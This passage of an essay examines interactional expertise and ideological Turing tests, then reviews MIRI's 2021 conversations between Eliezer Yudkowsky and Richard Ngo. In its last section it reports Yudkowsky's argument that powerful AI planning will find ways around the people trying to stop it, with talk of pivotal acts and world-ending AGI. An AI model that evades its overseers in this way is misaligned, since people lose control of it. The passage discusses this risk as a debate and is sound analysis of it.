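Collins and Evans's strong interactional hypothesis is a bold conjecture that turns the principle into a prediction about tests. It holds that, in principle, no test confined to language could distinguish the fluency that a purely interactional expert can reach from that of "a full-blown contributory expert". Because the claim is about what is possible in principle, it is consistent with most people failing such a test after a year among physicists.

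Collins and Evans warn that the hypothesis is hard to prove or refute, because a clean test needs players who are fully immersed in the talk but have no practical experience. Their own experiments show why such players are rare. Most colour-blind people see some colours, so one who passes may have learned partly by seeing them. Some of the blind players had been able to see for a few years. In Arsal's experiment, five of the eight blind players could make out hand movements or very large shapes, but still failed. Collins and Evans have also said that the hypothesis needs modifying, since some conditions people are born with affect early brain development.

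Collins has a further argument that does not depend on the games. Detecting gravitational waves takes many specialists. One might work on mirrors and another on data analysis, and each must understand the other's problems well enough to fit their work together. Neither has done the other's job, so Collins concludes that they understand it through a shared language. If so, a sociologist who has learned that language may lack only one practical skill that any given specialist has. Collins also points to technical managers such as Gary Sanders, who ran the LIGO detector project and then managed the building of a giant telescope.

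I expect this argument to persuade most people that we can gain a great deal of practical understanding through talk, but it does not show that we can gain all of it that way. The mirror specialist has some practice of his own and years of training in physics, and either may help him follow his colleague.

### Whether understanding needs a body or practice

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that practice was essential. He had argued since 1967 that computers would need bodies to be intelligent, and he debated the point with Collins from the early 1990s until he died in 2017. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat offered Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, as a counterexample. She had been blind and severely disabled from birth but had become fluent through long conversations with her carers. Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger replied that Madeleine did have a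 body, with a sense of front and back.

Collins used to side with Lenat, but he now thinks Madeleine could learn to talk only because she had a human brain, which evolved along with human bodies and human speech. Cats and dogs grow up in human homes and never learn to speak. Collins therefore no longer thinks her case shows that a machine could do without a body, though he still thinks it shows what a person can learn from talk.

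Collins replies that, in the case of people, Dreyfus confused what a group needs with what each member needs. A sense of front and back cannot explain why a coach would need to have played the sport, because coaches who never played have that sense too. Selinger also suggested that someone with a body can extrapolate from one activity to another. Collins replies that, without some limit on extrapolation, practising anything would let a person understand everything, and there would be no specialists. According to Collins, Dreyfus was driven to say that no coach could be any good without having practised at the highest level. Selinger would probably object to this summary, since he accused Collins in the title of a 2008 paper of depicting Dreyfus's critique incorrectly.

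Collins doubts that talk could let anyone imagine childbirth or torture as those who have been through them can. A critic of his draft similarly argued that a white person who immerses herself in black culture would have to suffer racism for the immersion to be real. Collins answers that interactional expertise lies somewhere between having an experience and knowing a list of facts about it. Beyond that he sidesteps the question, and counts people as understanding a practice if they can pass an Imitation Game about it. This definition makes understanding measurable, but it also means that the game cannot show whether those who pass still lack something.

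None of this should worry a laboratory researcher who wants to learn MIRI's outlook. He has the same kind of body as the people he is listening to, and much of what they do is argument and mathematics. But if the strong view that Collins attributes to Dreyfus is right, the researcher would have to try to solve MIRI's problems himself before he understood them.

Rodrigo Ribeiro, who worked on the colour-blindness experiments, has raised a more practical difficulty. Collins and Evans report his finding that people who are more deeply immersed in practical matters tend to understand them better. They reply that this is to be expected, because people who spend more time around a practice also hear more talk about it. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to compare people who had heard the same amount of talk but had done different amounts of the work. Collins and Evans suggest starting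 with the assumption that a person needs physical immersion to get access to the talk, and then trying to disprove it.

Collins's own early work supports Ribeiro to some extent. In the 1970s he studied scientists who were trying to build a new kind of laser, and found that even with detailed published instructions, nobody got one working without spending time with people who had already built one. This tested practical skill rather than talk, but it suggests how much newcomers miss when they stay away from the workplace. Collins agrees that watching the work, and even taking part a little, will almost certainly make learning quicker and easier, but he denies that it is necessary. He once tried to learn the theory of amorphous semiconductors by immersing himself in the talk, and failed.

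Learning a field through talk alone will probably take longer, and may not succeed. A few months of working on MIRI's problems with its researchers could help someone understand MIRI better than years of reading their arguments, even if the benefit came only from the conversations.

### How much talk counts

Mads Goddiksen, Kathryn Plaisance and Eric Kennedy accept that interactional expertise exists, but argue about who has it. Collins and Evans object that Goddiksen's treatment would let ordinary classroom education count. They say students and teaching assistants learn to talk about science as teachers present it, which is far from how scientists at the frontier talk. Someone who finished a reading course on AI alignment would be in the students' position, knowing the standard arguments but not necessarily which of them researchers had stopped taking seriously.

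Plaisance and Kennedy want to define an interactional expert more broadly, as somebody who can "interact interestingly" with a field's practitioners. They took the phrase from Collins and Evans's own 2002 paper. They want scientists to recognise the knowledge of people outside science, and they object that the Imitation Game may set an impossibly high standard.

Collins and Evans reply that the 2002 wording described what a sociologist needs in order to study scientists, and that they do not require anyone to pass the game. They call the broader idea "interactional expertise lite". They worry about the MMR vaccine controversy, in which parents who had seen their children develop symptoms of autism soon after the injection believed they knew it was the cause. The parents cared deeply and had strong, engaging views, but they had not spent time among the specialists and could not tell which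 papers to ignore. Plaisance and Kennedy do require an interactional expert to know the key concepts and understand the expert community, but Collins and Evans object that people who lack this knowledge often believe they have it.

They propose instead that anyone who claims the expertise should ask himself how long he has spent in the specialists' conversation, whether he knows without being told which publications they find credible, and whether he could pass an Imitation Game. When a real game isn't possible, they accept an imaginary one, limited to technical questions, as a poor second best. The imaginary game has the same weakness they find in the broader definition, since an overconfident person will imagine that he passes. Collins misjudged the physics of gravity gradients through similar overconfidence when he marked the specialists' answers against his own.

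One argument for the broader definition is that people can be useful to a field before they could pass for members of it. AIDS activists in the 1980s and 1990s pressed scientists to change how they tested treatments, and Collins and Evans themselves credit part of the activists' success to interactional expertise. The sociologist Steven Epstein, who wrote the main study of those activists, thinks this expertise mattered less than Collins and Evans say. A critic could likewise ask MIRI's researchers a question that improves their work without being able to answer questions as one of them.

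Fluency also does not entitle anyone to a say in the decision. After his argument with Barry Barish about noise in LIGO, Collins wrote that the judgement remained Barish's, because Barish had to act on it and take responsibility, whereas "nothing turns on what I think". He thought this might change if lives were at stake, as in an imagined case where gravitational waves caused cancer in people who lived near power lines. An outsider who knew the field well might then reasonably press specialists to state the doubts they had got used to discounting so that they could get on with their work. Collins and Evans add that the specialists should keep their view of the physics but tell whoever makes the political decision how uncertain they are, and that doubt too small to justify more research might still justify caution.

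## Ideological Turing tests on politics, religion and diet

In politics and religion, the pretender thinks the people he imitates are wrong, unlike a colour-blind man posing as someone with normal vision. Each side also often accuses the other of never having listened. In a 2011 interview, the economist and columnist Paul Krugman said that American liberals could explain what conservatives thought because they paid attention, but that conservatives could not explain what liberals thought. He said that fierce opponents of Keynesian economics, which recommends government spending in a slump, "can't get it remotely right" when they try to explain a Keynesian argument.

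Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, replied on the blog Econlib that this could be tested by experiment. He would join five liberals with doctorates in social science in a chat room, and liberal readers would question all six for an hour and vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would then do the same among five libertarians. Even a perfect impostor would get one vote in six on average, because voters would be guessing. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman, and that any libertarian with a doctorate from a top-ten social science programme would too. According to Leah Libresco's *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument* (2013), Krugman did not take up the offer.

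Caplan expected to win because, when he was a student at Princeton, nobody could get a doctorate in economics without learning basic Keynesian theory, but it was easy to get one without learning how libertarians differ from conservatives. He also agreed that a fair test must compare people in the same line of work, since it would prove little if Krugman explained conservatism better than a talk-show host explained liberalism.

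### Caplan's two inferences

Caplan also thought that the test could help people judge which views are true. He argued that a position is less likely to be correct if someone can explain it correctly and still rejects it, and more likely to be correct if learning to explain it leads almost automatically to agreeing with it. His example was free trade.

When people who understand a view reject it, that is some evidence against it, but it is easy to overlook the people who understand the opposite view and reject that one. Suppose that 30 of every 100 people who can explain a true view reject it, and that 60 of every 100 who can explain a false view reject it. Meeting one well-informed dissenter should then halve the odds that the view is true. But if the question has only two answers, meeting someone who understands the opposite view equally well and rejects it should double the odds again.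 Caplan therefore needs to know what share of the people who understand each view reject it. He could not learn this from his chat room, because people enter it after they have chosen a side. Anyone who came to understand libertarianism and was convinced by it would be one of the five real libertarians.

A different problem with the inference from agreement is that people tend to study what already attracts them. Most people who can explain the doctrine of the Trinity in detail are probably Christians, and many of them learned it because they were Christians. Free trade is less affected than most examples because economics students have to learn the argument for it whether they like it or not, though their teachers mostly accept it.

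David Friedman, one of Caplan's readers, drew a more modest conclusion that avoids both problems. In 1964, when he was a Harvard undergraduate, a friendly stranger asked him how he could support Barry Goldwater, the conservative Republican candidate for president. On issue after issue, Friedman gave an argument that the stranger had clearly never heard and could not immediately answer. The stranger eventually asked, tentatively, whether he was defending Goldwater as a joke. Friedman concluded that people who can't argue the other side about as well as its supporters should not be very confident in their own views. This conclusion concerns how much the stranger should have trusted his own judgement, so it holds whether or not Goldwater was right.

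### Attempts under the writer's own name

Several bloggers tried the test within days, but they signed their entries. Econlib (2011) linked to an attempt by the economist Brad DeLong, who is not a libertarian, to reconstruct the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick's argument in fourteen steps. One reader objected that nine of the steps contained claims Nozick did not make, and another thought DeLong was only making fun of libertarians. Caplan posed as a conservative. One reader said the imitation fooled him, while another thought it sounded like a left-leaning moderate. A third pointed out that these were not Turing tests, since everybody knew who had written them.

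Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor, made the most careful attempt at the test. He had argued on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that non-liberal academics know liberal arguments better than liberal academics know non-liberal ones, because they work surrounded by liberal arguments. He then wrote a defence of liberalism to prove it. More readers thought he had failed than succeeded. The physicist Sean Carroll, in Preposterous Universe's *The Atheism/Religion Turing Test*, thought Somin did okay, but that the liberal he was imitating sometimes seemed more concerned with disputing libertarianism than with making a positive case.

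Somin's explanation of why he failed, also on The Volokh Conspiracy, is more useful than a pass would have been. His readers knew he was a libertarian and were on their guard. He had also improved the liberal case by his own standards, which made it sound like him. He left out the harsh rhetoric that many committed liberals use, such as calling defenders of the market apologists for corporations, and he answered the standard objections as he went along, as he does when arguing for his own views. He picked market failure, poverty and discrimination partly because he thought the left had a relatively strong case there, and he wrote about absolute poverty, not inequality, for the same reason. The liberal he played also liked mainstream economics and judged policies by their consequences, as Somin does, whereas many liberals do neither.

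Caplan expected similar trouble. In a later Econlib post (2011), he listed things that might expose him, including a subculture's current vocabulary and moods he is bad at faking, such as ambivalence and angst. He thought a liberal of the 1930s would be easier to imitate in some ways than a liberal of 2011. He also worried about questions that ask for arguments, because he would get carried away and forget that they also test whether a player knows what people on the other side take for granted. The books he studied at Princeton covered none of this. Years later, on Econlib, he admitted that he had "met my match" in a column that described free-market dogma as the reigning economic policy of the United States.

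### Atheists and Christians

Leah Libresco, then an atheist who blogged about religion, ran the first of several anonymous tests in the summer of 2011. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, fifteen people answered four questions as atheists and then four as Christians, whatever their own beliefs. Eight were Christians, six were atheists, including Libresco, and one was neither. Readers then rated each set of answers on a four-point scale from atheist to Christian.

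The table shows how many judges from the imitated group leaned towards believing each entry. The averages exclude the fifteenth player and are calculated from the individual scores that Libresco published on Patheos, the religion site that hosted her blog, and in Patheos' *Christian Round Winners*.

| Round | Judges | Genuine entries believed | Fake entries believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering as atheists | 1,133 atheists | 56% on average (36% to 71%) | 62% on average (25% to 94%) |
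| Answering as Christians | 93 Christians | 59% on average (30% to 76%) | 49% on average (23% to 78%) |

In the atheist round, the three most convincing entrants were all Christians. The best of them, who signed as Kat, convinced 94 per cent of the atheist judges. In the Christian round, Libresco convinced 78 per cent of the judges, more than any real Christian did, but Kat ranked first under Libresco's scoring because more judges were sure of her.

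The result is weak evidence that Christians understand atheists better than atheists understand themselves. The 1,133 judges make each entry's score precise, but the comparison between groups depends on only fourteen writers, whose scores ranged from 23 to 94 per cent. One or two different volunteers could have reversed it. In 2013 Libresco offered another explanation, that she had written boring questions for the atheist round, with answers that were easy to guess.

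She ran the test again in later years with similar results. Patheos' *Christian Round Winners [Turing 2012]* (2012) reports that the top three in that year's Christian round were real Christians, whom 85 to 88 per cent of Christian judges believed. Two atheists passed, with 68 and 60 per cent, and the next best atheist got 38. Libresco explained in Patheos' *Returning to Turing Test Methodology* (2012) that each entry had its own survey that year, and that far fewer people judged the later entries than the early ones. Patheos' *Atheist Round Winners [Turing 2013]* (2013) reports that two Catholics again beat all five real atheists in the 2013 atheist round. The better of the two, Gilbert, persuaded 74 per cent of the atheist judges.

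Libresco, the atheist who had passed so well as a Christian, later became a Catholic. The C.S. Lewis Institute's *How Should We Live?* traces her conversion to the intelligent Christians she met at Yale and her search for a basis for objective morality. Some of the same friendships may well have helped her to pass, so her conversion may be weaker support for Caplan's inference from agreement than it seems.

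### Diet, social justice and a party game

In 2015 a member of LessWrong ran an ideological Turing test on eating meat, a question that divides the site's readers. The organiser explained in *Vegetarian/Omnivore Ideological Turing Test Judging Round!* that one coin flip decided whether a judge would read a vegetarian or an omnivore entry, and another decided whether the entry was genuine. Judges gave a probability that each entry was genuine, which is more informative than a vote because it lets them express uncertainty.

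The 53 judges read thirteen entries, and 51.1 per cent of their judgements were correct. On average, they gave impostors a 59 per cent probability of being genuine and real believers 55 per cent. The vegetarian judges did no better than the omnivores, even on vegetarian entries. The organiser scored each judge with a rule that added points for confident right answers and subtracted more for confident wrong ones. A judge who answered "50 per cent" every time would have scored zero. The average score was −543, and only eight judges scored above zero.

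Vegetarianism may be an easy position to fake. One judge said a thoughtful person could become a vegetarian by changing one or two opinions, such as how much a chicken's suffering matters, whereas changing religion means changing far more. Another found the essays on both sides strange, because LessWrong's vegetarians worry about the suffering of wild animals and its omnivores look forward to lab-grown meat. Knowing only ordinary vegetarians would therefore have been little help in judging the essays.

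*Intellectual Turing Test* (ozymandias, 2016) invited supporters and opponents of social justice activism to imitate each other, because ozymandias's blog had plenty of readers on both sides. The supporter who best imitated an opponent persuaded 85 per cent of readers, according to Alas, Blog's *Intellectual Turing Test Results*. The runner-up, who wrote that post, persuaded 75 per cent. His honest entry tied for the most suspicious among real supporters' entries, which he blamed on haste.

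Joshua Fox (2018), in *Ideological Turing Test*, described a live version that LessWrong groups in Tel Aviv and Jerusalem played in February 2018. A speaker chose a topic and argued for it for 90 seconds and against it for 90 seconds. The audience then voted on whether each speech was convincing and what the speaker actually believed. Topics included veganism, Scientology and "AI foom", the idea that an AI could improve itself to superhuman ability very quickly. Fox gave no scores, but he noticed that the most entertaining topics are useless for guessing a speaker's real view, since everybody in the room knows what a LessWrong reader thinks of Scientology. An alignment test would have the same problem if the judges already knew the players' views.

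### Controlled studies

Bloggers' readers are unusual people, and the players in these tests volunteered. Psychologists have run larger tests on more ordinary participants, but the studies measure different things and their results conflict.

The earliest such test appeared long before Caplan's proposal. A later Econlib post quotes an account of a 1972 study by Dawes, Singer and Lemons, who recruited students for and against the Vietnam War and had them write statements that a typical "hawk" and a typical "dove" on campus would endorse. Other hawks and doves then said whether they agreed with the statements meant for their own side. Both groups rejected more of the statements written by their opponents than of those written by their own side, so by this measure the students did not understand each other well.

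Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, used nearly the same method in Britain and got a more encouraging result. Their 600 writers were vegans and non-vegans, supporters and opponents of Covid vaccines, and people who had voted for and against leaving the European Union. Each writer gave three reasons for their own position and three that an opponent might give, and people from both sides then rated how far they agreed with the reasons. A writer passed if opponents agreed with the imitated reasons at least as much as with reasons written by their own side. Brand and colleagues found high levels of mutual understanding on all three topics. The writers who passed were also less likely to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational. Understanding may soften people's opinions, or people with milder opinions may listen more closely to the other side.

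The raters did not have to guess who had written each reason, and a reason that appeals to everyone will score well. Someone who argues for leaving the European Union better than most leavers would can pass this test but might fail Caplan's.

Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols kept closer to Caplan's version of the test. In 2019 they asked 902 American Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words explaining why they belonged to a party, with a random half posing as members of the party they opposed. Writers earned a bonus if most readers believed them. Another 746 partisans each read 16 statements and earned money for spotting the fakes. In *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* (Experimental History), Mastroianni reports that readers did no better than chance, even on statements from their own party. Strong partisans faked as well as moderates.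 The writers could not predict which of their own statements would succeed, so a player's feeling that he has understood the other side is probably poor evidence that he has.

One statistical model correctly classified about 70 per cent of the statements as real or fake, and a later one did better, so real and fake partisans wrote differently in ways that human readers missed. A hundred-word statement is also easy to fake, because American adults know which party wants to limit immigration. One of Mastroianni's readers objected that a test without questions was not a Turing test. Mastroianni agreed that longer statements or live questioning might expose the fakes, but he had no plans to try either.

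Mastroianni also discusses surveys in which members of each party predict the other party's answers and do badly. Democrats underestimate how many Republicans think that sexism exists, and Republicans overestimate how many Democrats want open borders. He suspects that the surveys exaggerate the misunderstanding, because researchers choose questions that they expect people to get wrong and because some participants use their answers to express dislike. The survey results are also compatible with his own, because a Democrat can pass as a Republican by inventing one believable Republican, without knowing how common each opinion is among millions of them. Similarly, a critic of MIRI could imitate one of its researchers well without knowing how many of them hold each opinion in the imitation.

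Mastroianni also cites a less encouraging study by Mike Yeomans, who found that people were poor at pretending to support or oppose Obama's health care law. He guesses that the result may differ from the others because of the issue, or because Yeomans asked only for a list of arguments. But Brand and colleagues also asked only for lists, and their participants did well. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) had 203 people defend their own side or the opposite one, but measured whether this made them less hostile to their opponents, which is different from how accurately they imitated them.

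### Recitation, stereotypes and minorities

The economist Noah Smith argued on his blog Noahpinion that a person could pass an ideological Turing test without understanding the ideology. He compared the test to the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who knows no Chinese but follows a rule book so well that people outside the room think he does. Smith answered a question about Austrian economics, a free-market school that starts from the axiom that humans act, then admitted that he had copied the answer from an Austrian-school website and that it made no sense to him. He thought an ideology raises a limited number of questions, so a patient impostor could memorise and reword the answers. He also cited Alan Sokal's sham paper as an example.

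The Sokal case is weaker than it looks. One of Smith's readers recalled the journal's editors saying that they would have rejected the paper from a humanities scholar and accepted it because a physicist had written it. If so, they knew that Sokal was an outsider and were pleased to have him as an ally. Memorising is a more serious problem for written tests. Mastroianni and his colleagues had to throw out statements copied from the internet, and presumably missed some that people had reworded. Memorising would be harder in conversation. Collins could not have looked up Barry Barish's objection about LIGO's prototype, and another of Smith's readers noted that mathematics teachers catch memorisers by changing the question slightly.

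Smith also asked what to do with somebody who passes and then says that he understood nothing. That person did understand by Collins's definition, though most people would probably want to question him further. Smith complained that nobody runs the test properly, and that people usually say "you couldn't pass an ideological Turing test" to make an opponent argue on the speaker's terms. He later agreed that trying to understand one's opponents is good, and that the hypothetical test is useful if it motivates people to do so.

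The judges are another weakness, because they compare an entry with their own idea of someone who holds the view. Libresco found that one Catholic won easily as an atheist partly because many atheist judges could not imagine a Christian enjoying the webcomic *Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal*. When Gilbert won in 2013, she wondered how many votes he gained by mentioning "System 1" and "System 2", psychologists' terms for fast and slow thinking. This habit also hurts sincere entrants. The Christian blogger Christian H. convinced only 35 per cent of Christian judges in 2012, and in Patheos' *Christian Round Winners [Turing 2013]* (2013) he was the real Christian they believed least. Another sincere Christian got 21 per cent in 2012. Libresco suspected that her Christian readers, who were fairly conservative, did not recognise other kinds of Christian. In her 2015 test, according to Patheos'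 *Sophisters, Economists, and Calculators Succeed on the Last ITT Question*, one Christian's answer about private alternatives to government convinced 67 per cent of the non-Christian judges, though there were only 36 replies. A real atheist who said he would rather work out the answers for himself convinced 28 per cent.

A pretender's score means little until it is compared with the scores of real members on the same questions. If real atheists convince only half of the judges on average, an impostor who also convinces half has done as well as anyone can expect. Judges from outside the group are even less accurate. In 2011 atheists also rated the Christian entries, and they gave the highest rating to Libresco, who was an atheist at the time.

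Caplan's bet may give minorities an unfair advantage. A Jewish reader of his post said that he could pose as a Christian far better than his Christian friends could pose as Jews, because he had grown up surrounded by Christians. Somin makes the same argument about academics, and the Imitation Games with colour-blind players also suggest a minority advantage. The tests on beliefs give the idea less support. Atheists are a minority in America, yet Libresco's Christians did better at playing atheists than her atheists did at playing Christians. The Christians may have been a minority among her readers, since 1,133 atheists and only 123 Christians judged the atheist round, though the Christian round drew 93 Christians and 85 atheists. Mastroianni and his colleagues found that living among opponents, for instance as a Democrat in a Republican state or with many Republican friends, changed people's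 performance by five percentage points at most. But nearly everybody in America hears both parties' slogans, so the extra exposure may have added little. MIRI's arguments are much less familiar, and someone who has heard them for years might have a larger advantage.

### Passing the test or building a steelman

In July 2022 Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at MIRI, published a LessWrong post whose title said that passing the ideological Turing test is good and steelmanning is "niche". Zack Davis replied in January 2024 with a post whose title called steelmanning normal and passing the test niche. LessWrong includes both in *Ideological Turing Tests*, its list of posts on the subject. Bensinger and Davis disagree about what a person should ordinarily do with an opposing view, and the answer depends largely on what that person wants to find out.

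For someone who wants to know whether a claim is true, the best argument for it matters most, even if nobody who holds the view has thought of it. Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a bridge, and the bridge's supporters have a bad argument about jobs. An engineer who opposes the bridge may notice a good argument about flood evacuation that they have missed. He ought to raise it, even though it would expose him immediately if he were posing as a supporter in an ideological Turing test. Passing the test would only have taught him to repeat the argument about jobs.

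Steelmanning is a poor way to find out what other people think, however. The engineer may come to believe that the bridge's supporters care about floods. If he then offers them a cheaper evacuation road, they will turn it down, and he will think them unreasonable. People who want to negotiate with opponents, predict what they will do, or find exactly where they disagree need to know their opponents' real reasons, including the ones they think are bad. Somin made a milder form of the same mistake when he gave his liberal the concerns that he himself found strongest.

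Fox found that most LessWrong players preferred to argue convincingly, while he preferred to play a believer, with some of the babble left in. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's rule for critics, which Brand and colleagues quote, falls between these approaches. A critic should restate his target's position so well that the target says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way". The critic may improve the wording and perhaps the argument, but the target decides whether the position is still his own.

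A steelman can also include only considerations whose force its writer already feels, which matters when someone claims to have an intuition he can't put into words. If Yudkowsky is right that part of his judgement can't be put into an argument, every steelman his critics write will lack that part, and they will have no way of noticing. A critic who tries to pass as Yudkowsky faces judges who might notice. If they are better judges than Libresco's readers were, the critic will learn that something is missing, even if they can't tell him what.

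## Long conversations between MIRI researchers and their critics

In the autumn of 2021, Yudkowsky spent many hours typing messages to people who knew his arguments well but did not share his pessimism. Nobody posed as anyone else, but participants kept restating each other's views, and the person whose view was restated often objected within a minute. The logs can therefore be read as a loose ideological Turing test in which that person is the judge. They are also relevant to whether long conversations can convey an intuition that its holder says he cannot put into words.

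MIRI ran the conversations on Discord, a chat service, and published them with very little editing. MIRI's index dates them from September to late November 2021, and the last log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), appeared in March 2022. One person who had not read them put their length at 500 pages. The critics included Richard Ngo (then at OpenAI), Paul Christiano, and Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Soares moderated Ngo's sessions. The participants argued about whether an AI could help save the world without being dangerous itself, how governments would react, how fast AI would improve, and how human intelligence evolved.

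Ngo and Yudkowsky talked on 5 and 8 September and again on 14 September, for more than three hours each time. In between, Ngo wrote summaries in a shared document, and Yudkowsky commented on them.

### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky's case begins with the first group to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can. He thinks other groups would soon build their own, and one of them would destroy the world by making its system too powerful. To prevent this, someone would first have to use an AGI to carry out what he calls a pivotal act. Ngo suggested the pivotal act could be a breakthrough in alignment research. He thought an AI might become very good at science long before it had goals of its own to pursue in the world.

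Yudkowsky replied that these abilities are hard to separate. If engineers train a system to drive red cars, it will be very close to being able to drive blue cars, whether they want that or not. In his view, any AI that does difficult work has to search through possible actions for ones that lead to a particular result. He calls this consequentialism, and thinks any strong search of this kind is dangerous because it will also find ways around the people who try to stop it.

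Yudkowsky told Ngo early on that he had not had much luck explaining this to anyone. He thought listeners would need "homework exercises", but he had not worked out which ones. As an illustration, he recalled being young enough to add 3 to 5 by counting "5, 6, 7" and to believe that a clever enough person could make the answer 7. Children who have not yet seen why this is impossible may need to move apples around a table, and then do it again with money. He said he happened to have "extra math talent" for seeing consequentialism, so other people would need more exercises than he did.

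Yudkowsky's own understanding had come from examples. Human intelligence and natural selection were not enough, and the idea became clear to him only when he wrote a story about time travel. In the story, a time loop has to be consistent, so whatever happens inside it must lead to somebody going back and starting it. The loop kills the people who built the time machine because they would otherwise have prevented the journey, though nothing in the loop wants them dead. He concluded that the danger comes from a process that reliably reaches its end point, whether or not the process has a mind.

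### Ngo restates Yudkowsky

Ngo offered to explain Yudkowsky's position back to him, and did so several times. He first described it as the view that mathematics, alignment research and taking over the world all need the same deep patterns of problem-solving, and that people overestimate how far an AI could get at any of them without those patterns. Yudkowsky objected that he was mostly worried about what would happen first, with methods like today's, rather than what was possible in principle, and Ngo changed the wording.

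Ngo's written summary of 8 September took three tries. He first wrote that our alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky complained that this amounted to "lying down and dying", because he thought people were on course to fail but could still change course. Ngo's second version said the techniques would be very far from adequate, and Yudkowsky again objected to the word "will". Yudkowsky accepted the sentence after Ngo added "on our current trajectory".

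Yudkowsky also asked Ngo to predict his answers, which is a harder test than restating a view. On 5 September he asked Ngo why Yudkowsky would consider science more dangerous for an AI than proving theorems. Ngo guessed that people have to read and judge scientific results, whereas a computer can check a proof. Yudkowsky said this was one factor. Ngo then guessed that science needs a lot of knowledge about the real world. Yudkowsky accepted that too, though he would have said that science means making up hypotheses about the world. Ngo did not name Yudkowsky's third factor, that designing an experiment is itself a kind of planning.

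Ngo did worse three days later, on the concept Yudkowsky had said he couldn't teach. Ngo pointed out that the part of the brain that recognises objects does so without pursuing a goal, and asked why a planning system couldn't produce plans in the same way. Yudkowsky asked him to predict the reply. Ngo predicted the familiar argument that an AI trained on people's ratings of its plans may learn to make plans that get high ratings rather than good plans.

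Yudkowsky then put that problem aside and supposed that the builders got the system they asked for. It would still produce plans, he argued, and a plan is a route to a chosen outcome, so asking for a planner that isn't consequentialist is like asking for "nonwet water". He said it makes no difference whether the AI or people carry out the plan. Ngo agreed that this was a good example of what Yudkowsky had been trying to explain.

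Ngo's next restatement of Yudkowsky's view went better. He said that people would build AIs that do very difficult tasks by searching over many options, and that this search would have to be general and flexible, which would make it hard to keep within safe limits. Yudkowsky objected only to the claim that such an AI "will need" this ability, because he thought very little is strictly necessary and was talking about what engineers were likely to build first. Soares, who knows Yudkowsky's view unusually well, said the summary seemed good to him.

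Yudkowsky did not restate Ngo's view in return. When Ngo asked for a summary on 5 September, Yudkowsky answered that he wasn't sure he could give one "in a non-straw way". On 14 September Soares suggested that each paraphrase the other's view to the other's satisfaction. Yudkowsky said he would have more trouble than usual, because he found "epistemic helplessness" painful to type out. Ngo said a few minutes later that he too was strongly against humble ignorance, and they moved on to another topic. Ngo's view was harder to restate than Yudkowsky's, because Ngo had mostly asked questions and made few claims of his own.

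Some of their trouble came from a misunderstood word rather than from deep intuitions. Yudkowsky had said that people should hold their minds open for a "miracle". Ngo took that to mean an event with a negligible chance of happening, so he did not hear it as practical advice. Yudkowsky meant any welcome surprise that his model does not predict, and he put the chance of one saving humanity at less than 10 per cent. After they cleared this up, more than six hours into their conversation, Ngo said he was "significantly less confident about how much we actually disagree".

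### Asking for advance predictions

On 14 September, Ngo asked what Yudkowsky's theory of consequentialism had successfully predicted. The theory is based on expected utility theory, which describes an agent that multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each plan, and pursues the plans with the highest totals. Ngo said that if this idea was deep enough to support confident claims about machines nobody has built, it ought to have revealed something surprising about things people can already check.

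Ngo and Yudkowsky spent about forty minutes on this question. Yudkowsky answered that the theory makes predictions all the time, but they are too obvious for anyone to notice. For example, it predicts that people want some things more than others, and that if a regulation stops somebody from making money in one way, he will look for another. Yudkowsky compared this to the theory that evolution shaped human psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. Nobody is impressed by that prediction because everybody already knew it, but organisms could have enjoyed rolling down hills instead.

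Ngo did not dispute that a theory earns some credit for fitting known facts, but he worried that people who find an elegant theory tend to exaggerate how well the facts support it. He thought their only reliable protection was to make predictions that could fail. He considered evolutionary psychology a good example, because some people had applied it far too widely and it was hard to tell when. Yudkowsky said there were only two known cases of general intelligence arising, natural selection and human beings, so nobody could expect a long record of successful experiments. He said a man lost in a forest guesses which way is north, trusting the guess less than he would a map, instead of complaining that he has no tested theory of forests. Ngo replied that he thought they were less lost than Yudkowsky did, so the weaknesses of the theory implying they were lost mattered.

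In one strong reply, Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo, who had cited Christiano's essay "Takeoff Speeds" with approval, had also demanded a list of its successful predictions. He suspected that people raise this kind of objection mainly against conclusions they dislike. The reply shows that Ngo needed to apply the same standard to Christiano, but not that Yudkowsky's theory is right.

The argument continued in the comments after MIRI published the log, and Shah and Yudkowsky include extracts from it. Yudkowsky thought Ngo was confusing two kinds of idea. Newtonian gravity is a theory about the world, which astronomers used to predict Neptune's existence. Probability theory is a tool for reasoning, and nobody rejects it for failing to make such predictions. He thought expected utility was more like probability theory, so Ngo should ask whether real minds approximate it, not whether it had made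 successful predictions. He added that explaining the difference properly would take a series of essays he didn't have time to write.

Ngo answered that he first had to know whether the abstraction made sense. If the investor George Soros claimed that something followed from his theory of "reflexivity", Ngo could not tell whether this was a real deduction or a suggestive metaphor, and he was in much the same position with consequentialism. He thought the best solution would be for Yudkowsky to explain the whole idea. Since Yudkowsky said that this was very hard, Ngo had asked for impressive predictions instead, as one might ask a confident person to bet.

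Yudkowsky was right that the two kinds of idea need different tests, but that doesn't answer most of Ngo's question. The disputed claim is that a neural network trained until it can do difficult research will behave enough like an expected utility maximizer to be dangerous. This is a claim about the world, as Newton's was, and the mathematics of expected utility, which is not in dispute, doesn't settle it.

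A commenter who shared much of Yudkowsky's outlook then gave Ngo the kind of example he had asked for. Bacteria can often turn one chemical into another and back again, which wastes energy if both reactions run at once. The commenter argued that expected utility theory predicts more than the absence of simple loops like this. At any moment, it should be possible to assign every chemical in the cell a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. A cell that broke this rule and got nothing in return would be strong evidence against the theory. The commenter knew of no experiment that had tested this. Ngo called it a very useful example and said that collecting more like it was among the most promising ways to close the gap between Yudkowsky and other people.

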